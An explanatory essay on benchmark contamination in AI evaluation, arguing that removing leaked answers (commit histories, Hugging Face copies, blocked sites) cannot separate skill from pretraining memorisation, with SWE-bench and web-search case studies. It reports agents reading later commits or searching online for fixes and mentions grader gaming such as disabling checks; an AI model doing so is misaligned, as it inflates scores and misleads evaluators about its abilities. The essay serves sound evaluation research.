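# Removing a model's access to leaked answers, and why that does not show what it memorised in pretraining

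## How an answer can reach a model, and what an ablation tests

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the model gets better at predicting text from a very large collection of documents, much of it from the public web. Later training is everything after pretraining, including fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that pass some check. It can add newer text and sometimes users' conversations. Developers usually state a training cutoff, and they say the training data contains little or no text from after that date.

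Evaluators test what a finished model can do by giving it tasks whose answers they already have. A standard set of such tasks is called a benchmark. Many newer tests use agents, which are models that work with tools such as a web browser or a command line over many steps. In any of these tests, if the model could reach the answer, a correct response may show only that the model found it. Evaluators who suspect this often remove the suspected source and run the test again. Success on the second run does not rule out cheating if the same answer may also have been in the training data, because removing a source from the run does not change what training has already stored in the model's weights.

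*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) compares the problem to an exam in which two students both score 92 per cent, one by working through the questions and the other after seeing the answer key. Evaluating an AI model is harder because the evaluator usually did not see its training.

### Contamination and memorisation

Contamination is the presence of test questions, answers or close equivalents in a model's training data. Researchers must choose what counts as a close equivalent, and *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (Fu, Uzuner and colleagues, 2025) makes that choice explicit with a rule b(x, x′), which returns 1 if two texts count as the same item and 0 if they do not. A model is contaminated by a test item x if its training data D contains at least one text x′ for which b(x, x′) = 1. If the rule requires identical wording, a translated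 copy of the test in the training data does not count as contamination. It does count if the rule also accepts near-duplicates, which are texts with the same content in other words, another language or another format. The strict rule can therefore miss a lot of contamination that affects scores. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on rephrased test items raised the scores of a model with 13 billion weights to the level of GPT-4's.

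In *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024) count as contamination any leak that provides a signal for the correct answer to at least one test item. This can include an answer without its question, or a different summary of a book used in the test. They exclude general language ability and practice on other examples of the same kind of task, although both raise scores. They also exclude test questions that leak without their answers, which some other researchers include.

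Memorisation, a narrower concept, means that a model performs well on an item only because that item, or a close equivalent, was in its training data. This is difficult to show because it requires a comparison with a model that never saw the item, which researchers can make only by training models with and without it.

A model can be contaminated without having memorised anything. In the studies that Fu and colleagues review, models recalled a text word for word only after repeated exposure to it, and such recall grew with model size and prompt length. Palavalli and colleagues continued the pretraining of GPT-2 Large, a small model by present standards, on test items in some runs and on similar material without test items in others. On summarising tasks, the two groups of models mostly scored about the same, so the gain seems to have come from practice with the genre. Larger models memorise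 more readily, so this result may not carry over to them.

### The leak channels

A leak channel is any route by which the answer, or a decisive part of it, can reach the model. The most obvious is the task files the evaluator provides. A software project's version history may already contain the repair the model is supposed to devise, or a solution may have been left in a configuration file. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman reviewed logs of earlier tests at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and found agents that had looked up newer versions of the code they were meant to fix. They call this solution contamination and distinguish it from grader gaming, in which a model exploits the scoring system, for example by disabling the checks its code has to pass. Grader gaming also invalidates a score, but it is not a leak because it doesn't give the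 model the answer.

Web search is another channel, and how much it reveals varies. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes search results that expose only a benchmark's name or question numbers, documents that contain a question's exact wording or very specific context, and pages that give the answer. An evaluator who blocks only the pages with answers may leave pages with the question's context available, which can considerably narrow the model's search for the answer.

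Training after pretraining can give a model answers that did not exist when pretraining ended. User data is one possible source. A researcher who pastes an unpublished argument into a chat gives it to the company that runs the model. Even if the company removes names and other identifying details before training on the chat, the idea may remain. Test material can also enter the training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the model Kimi K3.1 Pro, when asked to list its instructions for harmonising a chorale, gave four vocal ranges that appeared only in the hidden tests. The paper treats this as a sign of exposure in later training, but the evidence is only suggestive because nobody outside the developer has seen the data.

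The same paper has firmer evidence about pretraining. It examined base models, which are released as they stand after pretraining. One of them, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, answered a coding problem and then wrote out the next four problems of the same test with their reference solutions, including a typing error in the original. None of those four problems had been in its input.

Pretraining can also leak an answer without including the test. Angulo and colleagues distinguish four things that training data can reveal: the test item itself, the source material behind it, the later outcome of an event it asks about, and the general pattern it belongs to. A hold-out set, meaning test items that the developer never receives and so cannot train on, protects only against exposure to the item itself. Their example is a private clinical genetics test compiled from published case reports. No one has leaked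 the test, but the reports are on the web, and a model trained on them can answer by association.

The remaining channel is people. Someone who steers a run while knowing part of the answer can pass it on without any file or web page, by telling the model which approach to abandon or which lemma looks promising. A person's knowledge also shapes the result, less visibly and without any typed hint, when they run the model twenty times and keep the attempt that resembles a solution they already have in mind.

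### What an ablation measures

An ablation is an experiment that removes one component or source of information and measures how the result changes. Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence, brought the word into the field in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition, by analogy with biologists who remove part of an organism to learn what that part does. Engineers mostly use ablations on systems that combine several new parts. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) describes the usual leave-one-out method, which removes one part, reruns the system under the same conditions, and treats the difference in results as that part's contribution. Evaluators who suspect a leak remove a channel, for example by deleting the version history or blocking a website, and compare the scores.

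An ablation leaves all the other channels as they are, so a change in the score can be attributed to the channel that was removed. An unchanged score is harder to interpret. Suppose an answer can reach the model from both a file and memory, and either is sufficient. Deleting the file doesn't change the score, so the evaluator infers that the model had not used the file. If the evaluator could delete the memory instead, the score would again be unchanged, and the same reasoning would suggest that the model had not used memory. But if the model has no skill at the task, its correct answers must have come from at least one of the two, so at least one of these conclusions is false.

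*RMA* (2026) describes an agent for research mathematics. For one group of problems whose solutions were already public, the system stopped the agent from retrieving those solutions. The paper notes that this "does not rule out possible exposure through the backbone's pretraining data", where the backbone is the underlying language model.

Philosophers of causation call this structure overdetermination. David Lewis's influential 1973 account starts from the idea that a cause makes a difference, so that without it the effect would usually have been absent too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes several assassins who shoot a victim at the same moment. If each shot alone would have been fatal, the death does not depend on any one of them. Hitchcock (2007) notes that many philosophers treat such cases as counterexamples to the rule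 that causation requires dependence, though Lewis himself thought that people have no clear judgement about them either way. A related case, preemption, is closer to the situation of a model with a leaked file. Suzy's rock breaks a bottle that Billy's rock, just behind it, would have broken anyway, but Suzy's throw still caused the breakage. Likewise, if a model copies its answer from the file, the copying caused the answer even if the model could also have recalled it.

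### One hundred tasks and a leaked file

Suppose a test has 100 tasks. A model can solve 40 of them by reasoning and has memorised the answers to another 35. By an oversight, the task folder also contains a file with all 100 answers. With the file in place, the model scores 100. The evaluator then deletes the file and runs the test again, and the model scores 75. The 25-point drop correctly measures how much the file raised the score, but 75 overstates the model's real ability, which is 40, because it still includes the 35 memorised answers.

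The two scores could not have told the evaluator so. Write s for the number of tasks that the model solves by skill and m for the number of further tasks that it answers from memory. The second run gives

s + m = 75,

which is one equation with two unknowns. A skill of 40 with 35 memorised answers satisfies it. So does a skill of 75 with no memory, and so, for that matter, does no skill at all with 75 memorised answers. Angulo and colleagues call capability and leakage "observationally equivalent" in scores as leaderboards publish them, and this is a small instance of it.

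| | Leaked file present | Leaked file absent |
|---|---|---|
| Memory present | 100 (observed) | 75 (observed) |
| Memory absent | 100 (not observed) | 40 if the model had memorised 35 answers, 75 if it had memorised none (not observed) |

The ablation compares the two cells in the upper row. The effect of memorised answers is the difference between the two cells in the right-hand column, but the evaluator has no run that gives the score below the 75.

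In the lower row for the model with 35 memorised answers, deleting the file alone lowers the score by 25 points. Deleting the memory alone would not lower it, because the file covers every task. Deleting both would lower it by 60, which is 35 more than the sum of the two separate losses. This difference is called an interaction, and it arises when the effect of one factor depends on the state of another. For a model with a skill of 75 and no memory, deleting both lowers the score by 25 and the interaction is zero. In this example, then, the interaction is exactly the quantity the evaluator wants. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* warns that experiments that change one factor at a time cannot detect interactions, and recommends a factorial design, which runs every combination of factors. With k factors at L levels each, that takes L^k configurations, so here it would take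 four.

Similar gaps occur in ordinary engineering. *Fine-resolution land-use segmentation and synthetic image-label augmentation in the Kathmandu Valley* (2026) reports a mapping system that beat its baseline by 0.0925 on a standard measure of how well predicted areas match the true ones. When the researchers removed four components one at a time, the drops in score added up to 0.0284, less than a third of the improvement. They take this as a sign that the components overlap and compensate for one another. The evidence is thin, because they ran each configuration only once and did not train a version with all four components switched off, which they name as the most useful run still to do.

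The missing run is much harder to get for a language model. An evaluator can delete a file, but a memorised answer is spread through the same weights as the model's skills. Unlearning methods adjust the weights to suppress chosen knowledge. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) tested three of them on 8-billion-weight models from two families, but cautions that its results do not establish that the information is gone from the weights. A model that no longer produces an answer may still contain it. The lower row therefore requires another model, identical except that it was never trained on the answers, and for a commercial system only the developer can train one.

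Unlearning does the reverse of removing a leaked file: it targets what the model remembers and leaves outside sources available. In *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (2026), an unlearning method cut a model's score without tools on knowledge it was supposed to forget from 37.9 to 9.7 on one test, and from 57.7 to 44.6 on another. With tools, the same model scored close to what the original model had scored with tools. Someone who saw only the runs with tools would have concluded that memory contributed almost nothing.

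Tasks newer than the training data can partly substitute for the missing row. *RMA* argues that neither the questions nor the solutions in one of its problem sets could have been in the pretraining data. If that is right, the model could not have memorised those solutions in pretraining. But because these are different problems, a lower score on them might mean that the model had relied on memory for the other problems, or only that these are harder.

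### When the score falls

The opposite error is to treat a fall in the score as proof that the model lacked the skill. A model may copy answers even to tasks it could solve itself. For example, the model that can solve 75 of the 100 tasks and has memorised no answers may still copy all 100 while the file is there. A reviewer who reads the log will find copying on every task, and may wrongly infer that the model can't solve any of them by itself.

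In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) intervened on the internal workings of three language models to switch them between copying an answer from the prompt and recalling one from their weights. Switching them to copying was easy, but switching them back to recall was more fragile. The study did not compare copying with reasoning, so it is only loosely relevant here, but it suggests that seeing a model copy an answer is poor evidence about what else it could have done.

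Removing the leaked answers can also change how the model works. Researchers who delete parts of a neural network have seen this for years. Other parts adjust, so the experiment can underestimate the deleted part's importance, as *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) explains. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) adds that when several paths lead to the same conclusion, an ablation may bring out mechanisms that the network had not been using before. These findings concern the inside of networks, and deleting an answer file is a cruder intervention, but the same seems to apply here. The score of 75 comes from a model that had to work differently, so we cannot treat it as the first run's score minus the effect of copying.

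Removing the leak may also remove legitimate information. The folder with the answer file might also have held the software's documentation, and a blocked website might have carried background for half the tasks. Suppose the model could have solved 10 of the 25 lost tasks with the documentation. For the model with no memorised answers, the true skill is then 85, and the leak added 15 points. *Beyond receptive fields* (2026) documents a similar confound in networks that label sequences. Removing a component also cut a path that it shared with others, and the ablation attributed both losses to the component. Where such a path existed, the result differed by roughly a factor of ten from the result of retraining the network without the component.

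Even when a drop in scores does involve memory, the model may not have been reciting answers. *MemoReason* (2026) gave models documents to reason about, then replaced the familiar entities in them with fictitious ones, and scores fell. If the models had been recalling stored facts, their wrong answers should have matched the facts in the original documents. They rarely did, so familiarity had helped the models in some other way.

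Evaluators can also do the reverse and remove the legitimate means of reaching an answer, to see whether the model still succeeds. *An Overview of Computational Approaches for Interpretation Analysis* (2018) describes a check on an image classifier in which researchers masked the foreground to confirm that it was not guessing from the background. For language models, the equivalent is a closed-book run, in which the model has no search, files or other outside source and must answer from its weights. *Glasseek* (2026) uses such runs to test for leakage through the weights separately from leakage through the web. *ReplicationBench* (2025), which asks agents to reproduce results from astrophysics papers, took away the ability to run code and made the models guess. GPT-5 produced the right answer 2.5 per cent of the time, or 1.8 per cent when it could reason at length first. The paper concludes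 that leakage is not a concern in its set-up, but warns that the rate is not a strict upper limit. The rate could understate memorisation because a model might remember a method or a rough value but need code to turn it into an exact answer. On easier tasks, a closed-book run could instead overstate memorisation, since a model may work out the correct answer without having memorised it.

A careful ablation measures how much one channel contributes to the score under the conditions tested. Because a model's output varies from run to run, an experiment may be too small to detect a real change, so a statistically insignificant difference does not show that the score stayed the same. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* advises researchers to decide in advance the largest difference they would still call "the same", and to claim equality only if the whole 95 per cent confidence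 interval for the difference lies within that margin. With a margin of 2 points, an interval from −1 to +1.5 would support that claim, but one from −6 to +5 would leave the question open.

The conditions of an ablation include every channel left open. The leaked file raises the score by 25 points for the model with 35 memorised answers, but would raise it by 60 if the same model had not memorised them. An evaluator who reports the 25-point difference therefore needs to state that the training data was still an open channel.

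## Coding tests: hiding the repository's future still leaves the model's memory

SWE-bench, a widely used test of whether AI models can repair real software, had a leak similar to the answer file in the 100-task example. Agents could look up the correct repair in the folder they were working in. The maintainers have since closed that leak, but the repairs were public long before then, and models may have been trained on them.

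### How SWE-bench works

Open-source programmers usually keep their code in a repository, a shared folder with a record of every change, and many host it on the website GitHub. Bugs are reported there as issues, and programmers submit fixes as pull requests. SWE-bench, released in 2023, consists of 2,294 issues that the developers of 12 popular Python projects had already resolved.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the benchmark works. The model receives the text of an issue and the repository as it stood before the repair, and has to write a patch, a change to the code that fixes the issue. The evaluator then runs two sets of tests that the model never sees. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The second set already passes on the old code and is run again to check that the patch hasn't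 broken anything else. The model solves the task only if every test passes.

The reference solution, known as the gold patch, is the developers' own repair. The repair, the discussion around it and the later versions of the code were all public before anyone built the benchmark. *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan, 2025) cites an earlier count in which 94 per cent of the issues predated the training cutoffs of the most common models.

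Most published scores come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that OpenAI released in August 2024. Software engineers had reviewed 1,699 of the original problems and removed those with vague descriptions or unfair tests, so OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented the set as a more reliable measure. SWE-bench Pro is a later benchmark with longer, more complex tasks, 731 of them public. SWE-bench Multilingual covers other programming languages.

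### The repair in the commit history

Git, the program that records changes in most repositories, stores each change as a commit. An evaluator can use it to return the files to an earlier state, but the later commits may stay in the same folder. In September 2025, a report on SWE-bench's public issue tracker showed that agents had been reading these later commits. An agent could list every commit, including those made after the bug report, and find the fix there. In one run on pytest, a tool for testing Python code, the agent noted that the bug was already fixed in later versions and decided to apply the same fix to the old version.

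The maintainers had written code to hide the later history and believed it worked. They fixed the code, issued new copies of the test environment without the later commits, and did some further clean-up in early 2026. They thought the leak had affected only a tiny fraction of runs, mostly by recent models, but they based that estimate on a quick, preliminary search and had no automatic way to check existing runs.

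Later tests on related benchmarks found much larger effects. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports tests by Cursor, which sells a coding tool and its own coding models. Cursor replaced each repository's history with a single commit and blocked internet access except to approved sources of software packages. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest setting fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent, and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7 to 54.0. On SWE-bench Multilingual, they lost 9.1 and 7.5 points respectively. The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than a point on each benchmark.

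Cursor closed both channels at once, so its scores don't show how much each contributed. The web probably mattered more. Cursor had another AI agent read the logs of 731 runs by Opus 4.8, which judged that the model had found the fix online in 57 per cent of them and in the commit history in 9 per cent. The size of the drop also depends on the instructions, since the agents tried to look up answers more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping. Cursor promotes its own benchmark as an alternative, which is a reason for some caution, although its own model had the largest drop on Pro.

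According to the same review of the logs, Opus 4.8 had retrieved the repair in 63 per cent of its successful runs on Pro, or about 55 per cent of all the tasks. Yet its score fell by only 14 points when the channels were closed. Unless the reviewing agent was badly wrong, the model must have solved many of the same tasks again without access to the repairs it had copied. Its remaining score of 73.0 may therefore include answers from memory, like the 75 in the example of the 100 tasks, and so may the nearly unchanged score of Opus 4.6.

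### Naming the faulty file without seeing the code

We can learn more about memory from a reverse ablation, which removes the information the model is supposed to use. Before repairing a bug, a programmer has to find the file that contains it, and repositories in SWE-bench Verified have about 760 Python files on average. A model that names the right file without access to the repository must have relied on clues in the bug report or on something it learned in training. Success after an ordinary ablation may come from skill at exploring and repairing code, but here the model has no code to explore, so success is hard to explain without memory of some kind.

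Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, ran this test on ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They gave each model only the repository's name and the text of the issue, and asked for one file path. An answer was correct if it exactly matched the path of a file the developers had changed in their fix. On SWE-bench Verified, the models were right 60 to 76 per cent of the time, and OpenAI's o3 scored highest.

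*Agentless* (2024) examined a smaller selection of SWE-bench tasks and found that around half of the bug reports already contained the location of the file to edit. Liang and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without the reports that contained file paths or import statements, which can reveal a path. This lowered o3's score only from 76 to 70, but their simple filter may have missed locations described in ordinary words.

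A more serious objection is that the models may know these projects well. Django, a toolkit for building websites, accounts for a large share of the benchmark, and a programmer who had used it for years could probably guess many of the files too, from ordinary expertise rather than memory of the repair. Liang and colleagues collected three other groups of tasks that help test this: 200 SWE-bench tasks outside the Verified set, 217 newer issues from the benchmark's own repositories, and 245 issues from seven other popular Python projects.

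| Tasks | Correct file, all issues | Correct file, issues without paths or imports |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 60–76% | 50–70% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 57–71% | 50–65% |
| Newer issues, same repositories | 43–59% | 31–50% |
| Other popular repositories | 46–56% | 31–47% |

Every model did worse on newer issues from the benchmark's repositories than on the older ones. If familiarity with the repositories explained the high scores, the models should have done about as well on both. The newer issues were about as hard for them as issues from other popular projects, so knowing these particular repositories seems to have given little advantage. Liang and colleagues interpret the gap between the benchmark's repositories and the others as a bias towards the benchmark's repositories, but their figures fit better with memory of the older issues, or of text connected with them.

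One weakness of the comparison is that reviewers chose the Verified tasks partly for their clear descriptions, which could make the file easier to guess. This can't fully explain the gap, because every model also did better on the other SWE-bench tasks than on the newer issues, by 9 to 19 points. But a project's layout changes over time, so a model that had learned the old layout and none of the repairs would also do worse on new issues. The comparison could also understate memorisation, because most of the newer issues postdate the benchmark but not necessarily the models' training data, so the models may have seen some of those repairs too.

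Prathifkumar and colleagues ran a similar test on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet under two conditions. In one, the models saw only the issue, and in the other they also saw a list of the repository's files. The comparison tasks included SWE-rebench, a collection that keeps adding recent issues. With the list, Claude 3.5 named at least one correct file for 84 per cent of the Verified tasks and 87 per cent of the SWE-rebench tasks from January 2025, so the two groups were about equally easy. Without the list, its score fell to 35 per cent on the January tasks but only to 73 per cent on Verified, where it hardly needed the list.

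Task difficulty does not easily explain this, but SWE-rebench covers different repositories, so better knowledge of Django's layout could explain some of it. On BeetleBox, another comparison set, which drew on well-known projects such as Ansible and LangChain, Claude 3.5 fell from 69 to 43 per cent without the list. Liang and colleagues kept the repositories the same but couldn't separate memory from changes in layout, while Prathifkumar and colleagues gave the models the layout but changed the repositories. A better test than either would use newer issues from the benchmark's own repositories, with and without a list of files.

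Prathifkumar and colleagues put more weight on a stricter measure, the share of tasks for which the model named every file the repair changed. Without the list, Claude 3.5 did this for 65 per cent of Verified tasks and 12 per cent of BeetleBox tasks. That gap probably exaggerates the role of memory. Even with the list, the model named every file for only 21 per cent of BeetleBox tasks, which suggests that BeetleBox repairs usually involve more files.

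A model may also know which file to change without having memorised the change itself. Liang and colleagues tested for this memorisation by deleting the functions that the developers had repaired and asking models to rewrite them from the issue and the rest of the file. They then measured the share of five-token sequences in the answer that also appeared in the original code (a token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of one). The overlap differed greatly between models. For Claude 4 Opus it was 34.9 per cent on Verified and 18.2 per cent on newer issues from the same repositories, while for o3-mini it was 3.6 and 2.1 per cent.

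In a further test, the models saw only the lines before a repaired passage and had to continue the code. They reproduced at least one repaired passage exactly in 11.7 per cent (o3-mini) to 31.6 per cent (Claude 4 Opus) of Verified tasks. Some repairs are short enough to guess, and Liang and colleagues didn't run this test on newer code, so we don't know how many matches were guesses.

### OpenAI's search for memorised repairs

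OpenAI had selected the Verified tasks and used them to track its own models, but on 23 February 2026 it announced that it had stopped reporting scores on them. It had become suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its researchers considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue didn't clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1 or 4.2.

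To find out how common this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every Verified task. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the task's ID, description, gold patch and tests. GPT-5 had 15 turns to elicit details from the other model and could change its approach after each reply. Another model judged how much new information about the task each reply contained. Because GPT-5's questions could give away the answer, a second judge checked the strongest cases for hints. OpenAI staff then reviewed the published examples by hand.

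All three models could reproduce details of some tasks. GPT-5.2 produced the two lines of code that a repair had added when given a fragment of the task's description. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's number, produced details of the description and the exact change to a rule for valid usernames. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted four lines that a repair had deleted and the programmers' comment above them.

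The Claude example is weaker evidence than the other two. The question had already explained that the repair stopped a certain automatic conversion, and the lines Claude quoted were in the public code before the repair. A model that had memorised only the old file could have given the same answer. The lines that GPT-5.2 and Gemini produced didn't exist in the old files. The models could have learned them from the pull request or from any later copy of Django, but the source doesn't matter for the test. This also limits the objection about familiarity, because a model that knows a famous project well is likely to know its later versions. Those contain the repair, which is the same information the maintainers had removed from the commit history.

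These examples show that the models had memorised some answers, but OpenAI doesn't say for how many of the 500 tasks. Reciting a repair under persistent questioning also doesn't prove that the model used it during a normal test. The `edit_only` case is stronger evidence of use, because the recollection appeared while the model was solving the task. OpenAI also reports evidence that models succeed more often on problems they have seen in training, because they know details that the hidden tests require but the description omits. It concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training, and no longer reflected real progress in software development.

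OpenAI's other reason for dropping the benchmark was faulty tests. Engineers examined 138 tasks that o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. In 35.5 per cent of the 138, the tests required the repair to be written in a particular way and could reject correct solutions. In 18.8 per cent, they checked for features that the description didn't mention, and the remaining faulty tasks had other problems. Since OpenAI chose tasks that its model often failed, we can't apply these percentages to the whole benchmark. The research organisation Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* results page.

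Faulty tests would lower the score of a model that had never seen the repairs, but they can also help to reveal memorisation. If a test accepts only a function with a certain name, and the description never gives that name, a model that supplies it has either guessed well or seen the repair. The 59.4 per cent amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of the benchmark. If those tasks are as close to impossible as OpenAI believes, a model that had not seen the repairs would find it hard to score much above 84 per cent.

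OpenAI advised other developers to use SWE-bench Pro, where its questioning had found fewer and milder cases of memorisation and no model had produced a complete gold patch word for word. That is encouraging, but the models may still remember something useful. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI later estimated that about 30 per cent of Pro's tasks were also broken. *AgentSeal*, an audit described in a forum post, found public copies of uncertain date for 234 of Pro's 731 tasks, which shows only that developers could have trained on those tasks. It found direct overlap with a collection of code used for training for only 12.

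### Disguised repositories and newer tasks

The most recent of these studies, *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, September 2026), first measured how much models could recall about Verified tasks without the repository. Human experts revealed each issue to the model piece by piece, from general to specific, and checked its replies for correct details it hadn't yet been given. Every model showed some recall on more than 65 per cent of the tasks, but that figure includes the names of affected files and functions, which a model might know from general familiarity with the project. Every model also recalled parts of the patch or its tests on more than 18 per cent of the tasks, which is better evidence that it had seen the answer.

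Chen and colleagues then disguised the repositories while keeping the bugs. They reworded each issue, renamed files and functions, reordered the code, and rewrote the code near the bug without changing its behaviour. For example, Django's `QuerySet` could be renamed `LedgerSuite`. They ran the benchmark's tests on the reordered and rewritten versions to confirm that the code still worked and the bug remained.

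All four models did worse. GPT-5.4-mini fell from 46.8 to 35.6 per cent, GPT-5.1 from 44.6 to 36.2 and DeepSeek-v4-Flash from 72.8 to 66.8. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite fell from 56.7 to 42.3, but it attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of a leak. For the three models tested on each change separately, renaming lowered scores the most, by 6.0 to 7.4 points. Rewording the issue made no difference to two of them and lowered the third's score by 2 points.

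The new names may also have removed legitimate help. A programmer can infer something about what the code does from the name "Query", and may be misled by "Ledger" in its place. To check whether the disguise made the tasks harder, Chen and colleagues applied it to 110 SWE-rebench tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 17.27 per cent of them both with and without the disguise. They conclude that the disguise removes familiar cues without making the tasks harder.

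The control is too small to support that conclusion by itself. A score of 17.27 per cent means 19 solved tasks. On Verified, GPT-5.4-mini solved about a quarter fewer tasks when they were disguised. The same proportional drop here would be four or five tasks, a difference that chance could hide. Chen and colleagues also ran the control on only one model. The much lower score on the newer tasks isn't conclusive either, because those tasks may be harder. Code that was never public would avoid some of these problems, which is one reason Jain prefers benchmarks built on it.

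Even a perfect disguise would not erase the model's memory. In one Django task, the agent took 217 steps in the disguised repository, compared with 37 in the original, and eventually submitted the same patch. It may have worked out the repair from the unfamiliar code or recognised the old bug under its new names. GPT-5.4-mini's score of 35.6 per cent may still include repairs that it remembered.

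## Web search: blocking the sites that carry the answers

An evaluator can cut a coding agent off from most of the internet and still have a fair test, unless the test is meant to measure how well an agent searches or how much it gains from searching. For those tests, evaluators usually leave search on and block the sites known to carry the answers.

A search agent repeatedly sends queries to a search engine, which returns a ranked list of links with short extracts, and opens the pages that look useful. Many benchmarks are on the web, often with their answers, on sites such as Hugging Face, where researchers share models and datasets. Hard questions tend to have distinctive wording, so an agent that uses this wording in a query can find the answer key unintentionally, because a copy of the question may match the query better than any page about its subject.

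### Benchmark copies on Hugging Face

Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) named this problem in *Search-Time Data Contamination*. Search-time contamination occurs when an agent's search returns material derived from the test itself that gives clues to an answer. The researchers, at the data company Scale AI, tested three Perplexity search agents, whose settings let users block chosen websites. They used Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which has 2,500 expert-written questions; SimpleQA, which has short factual questions; and GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions.

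The researchers logged the address of every page the agents retrieved. They counted a question as contaminated if an address retrieved for it contained both "huggingface" and the name of the benchmark.

| Benchmark | Contaminated questions | Accuracy on them, compared with the other questions |
|---|---|---|
| HLE | about 3.4% | over 10 points higher for Sonar Pro, 20 for Sonar Deep Research |
| SimpleQA | 1.0–1.2% | about 7 points higher for two agents, 1.3 for the third |
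| GPQA | 1.9–4.2% | no higher, and sometimes lower |

The contaminated questions might have been easier than the others, so Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and ran the same questions again. Accuracy on them fell by about 15 per cent. The effect on the whole benchmark is small. If that figure means percentage points, a loss of 15 points on 3.4 per cent of the questions lowers an HLE score by about half a point, which matters mainly when two models are nearly tied.

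Han and colleagues also ran the full benchmarks under several restrictions. Blocking Hugging Face lowered scores on HLE and SimpleQA a little, while turning search off lowered them far more. Sonar Deep Research scored roughly three times as high on HLE with search as without it. GPQA scores barely moved under any restriction, which the researchers take to mean that the models can solve most of its questions without search. But GPQA had been public since 2023, so the models may also have memorised some of the answers.

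### What a blocklist leaves open

Blocking Hugging Face may still leave HLE's answers within reach of a web search, because anyone who downloaded the dataset may have uploaded it somewhere else. HLE's creators had restricted access to the official files, but other people had posted unrestricted copies. Some had also removed the canary string, a distinctive piece of text that developers use to recognise a test and keep it out of their training data. A copy without the string can get past that filter too, so the same file can leak answers through search now and through training later.

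Even if the evaluator blocks every copy of the dataset, its questions may still appear as examples in research papers, on homework sites or in forum threads about a model's surprising answer. If the evaluator blocks those pages too, the model may still find their text in search result snippets or in archived copies at other addresses.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a blocklist for HLE, which gives some idea of how far the test had spread online. The list has fewer than 30 patterns, and the search tools reject any page whose address contains one of them. Some patterns cover whole sites, including Hugging Face and the study sites Course Hero and Studocu. Others cover a single page, such as one discussion on Hacker News or one post on X. Anthropic probably added the single-page patterns after finding those pages, and a similar thread at a new address would get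 through.

Checking what a page contains catches more leaks than checking its address. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* measured how much of each question's wording appeared in the retrieved text, then had a language model judge whether the text gave the answer. On one medical benchmark, this method found 83.3 per cent of the leaks human reviewers had identified, with no false alarms. On MedMCQA, a large set of medical exam questions, the agent Tongyi Deep Research retrieved the answers to almost a quarter of the questions. Exam-preparation sites and forums freely repost such questions.

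An evaluator could instead allow only a few trusted sources, but those can contain answers too. The same study tested Valyu Deep Research, which appears to search curated sources such as PubMed, a database of medical research. It retrieved no leaked answers on 100 questions from MedQA, which draws on medical licensing exams, but its leakage rate was 78 per cent on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles. Han and colleagues also tried limiting the search to pages published before the benchmark, but this depends on accurate page dates.

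Even if the blocklist is complete, Claude Opus 4.6's training data may have included some of the blocked pages. Anthropic trained the model on public web pages up to May 2025, and HLE came out in January 2025.

### Subtracting the closed-book score

A closed-book run removes access to every website. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested six models this way on four benchmarks designed for agents that use tools. Each model had four attempts at each question and got credit if any was right, which gives higher scores than a single attempt would. Scores ranged from 20.4 to 62.0 per cent and averaged 38.9 per cent.

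One of the four was BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that OpenAI designed to test how well agents browse the web. MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5 per cent of them correctly without a browser. A correct answer on BrowseComp is therefore weak evidence that a model searched successfully, though MiniMax M2.5 may not have memorised the questions.

An evaluator might try to correct for this by subtracting the closed-book score from the score with search, but a model that answers more questions closed-book has fewer left to gain. With search, MiniMax M2.5 rose from 44.5 to 73.0, a gain of 28.5 points, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro rose from 20.4 to 69.8, a gain of 49.4. Part of that difference comes from MiniMax's higher closed-book score, so the gains alone don't show that DeepSeek is much better at research.

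The subtraction is also valid only if memory stops helping once the search begins. A typical BrowseComp question asks for the one person or thing that fits a set of clues, and candidates are hard to find but fairly easy to check. A model that half remembers the answer might guess wrongly in a closed-book run, then use search to look up several names until one fits. Subtracting the closed-book score would attribute that answer entirely to search, even though the model's memory helped it choose which names to look up.

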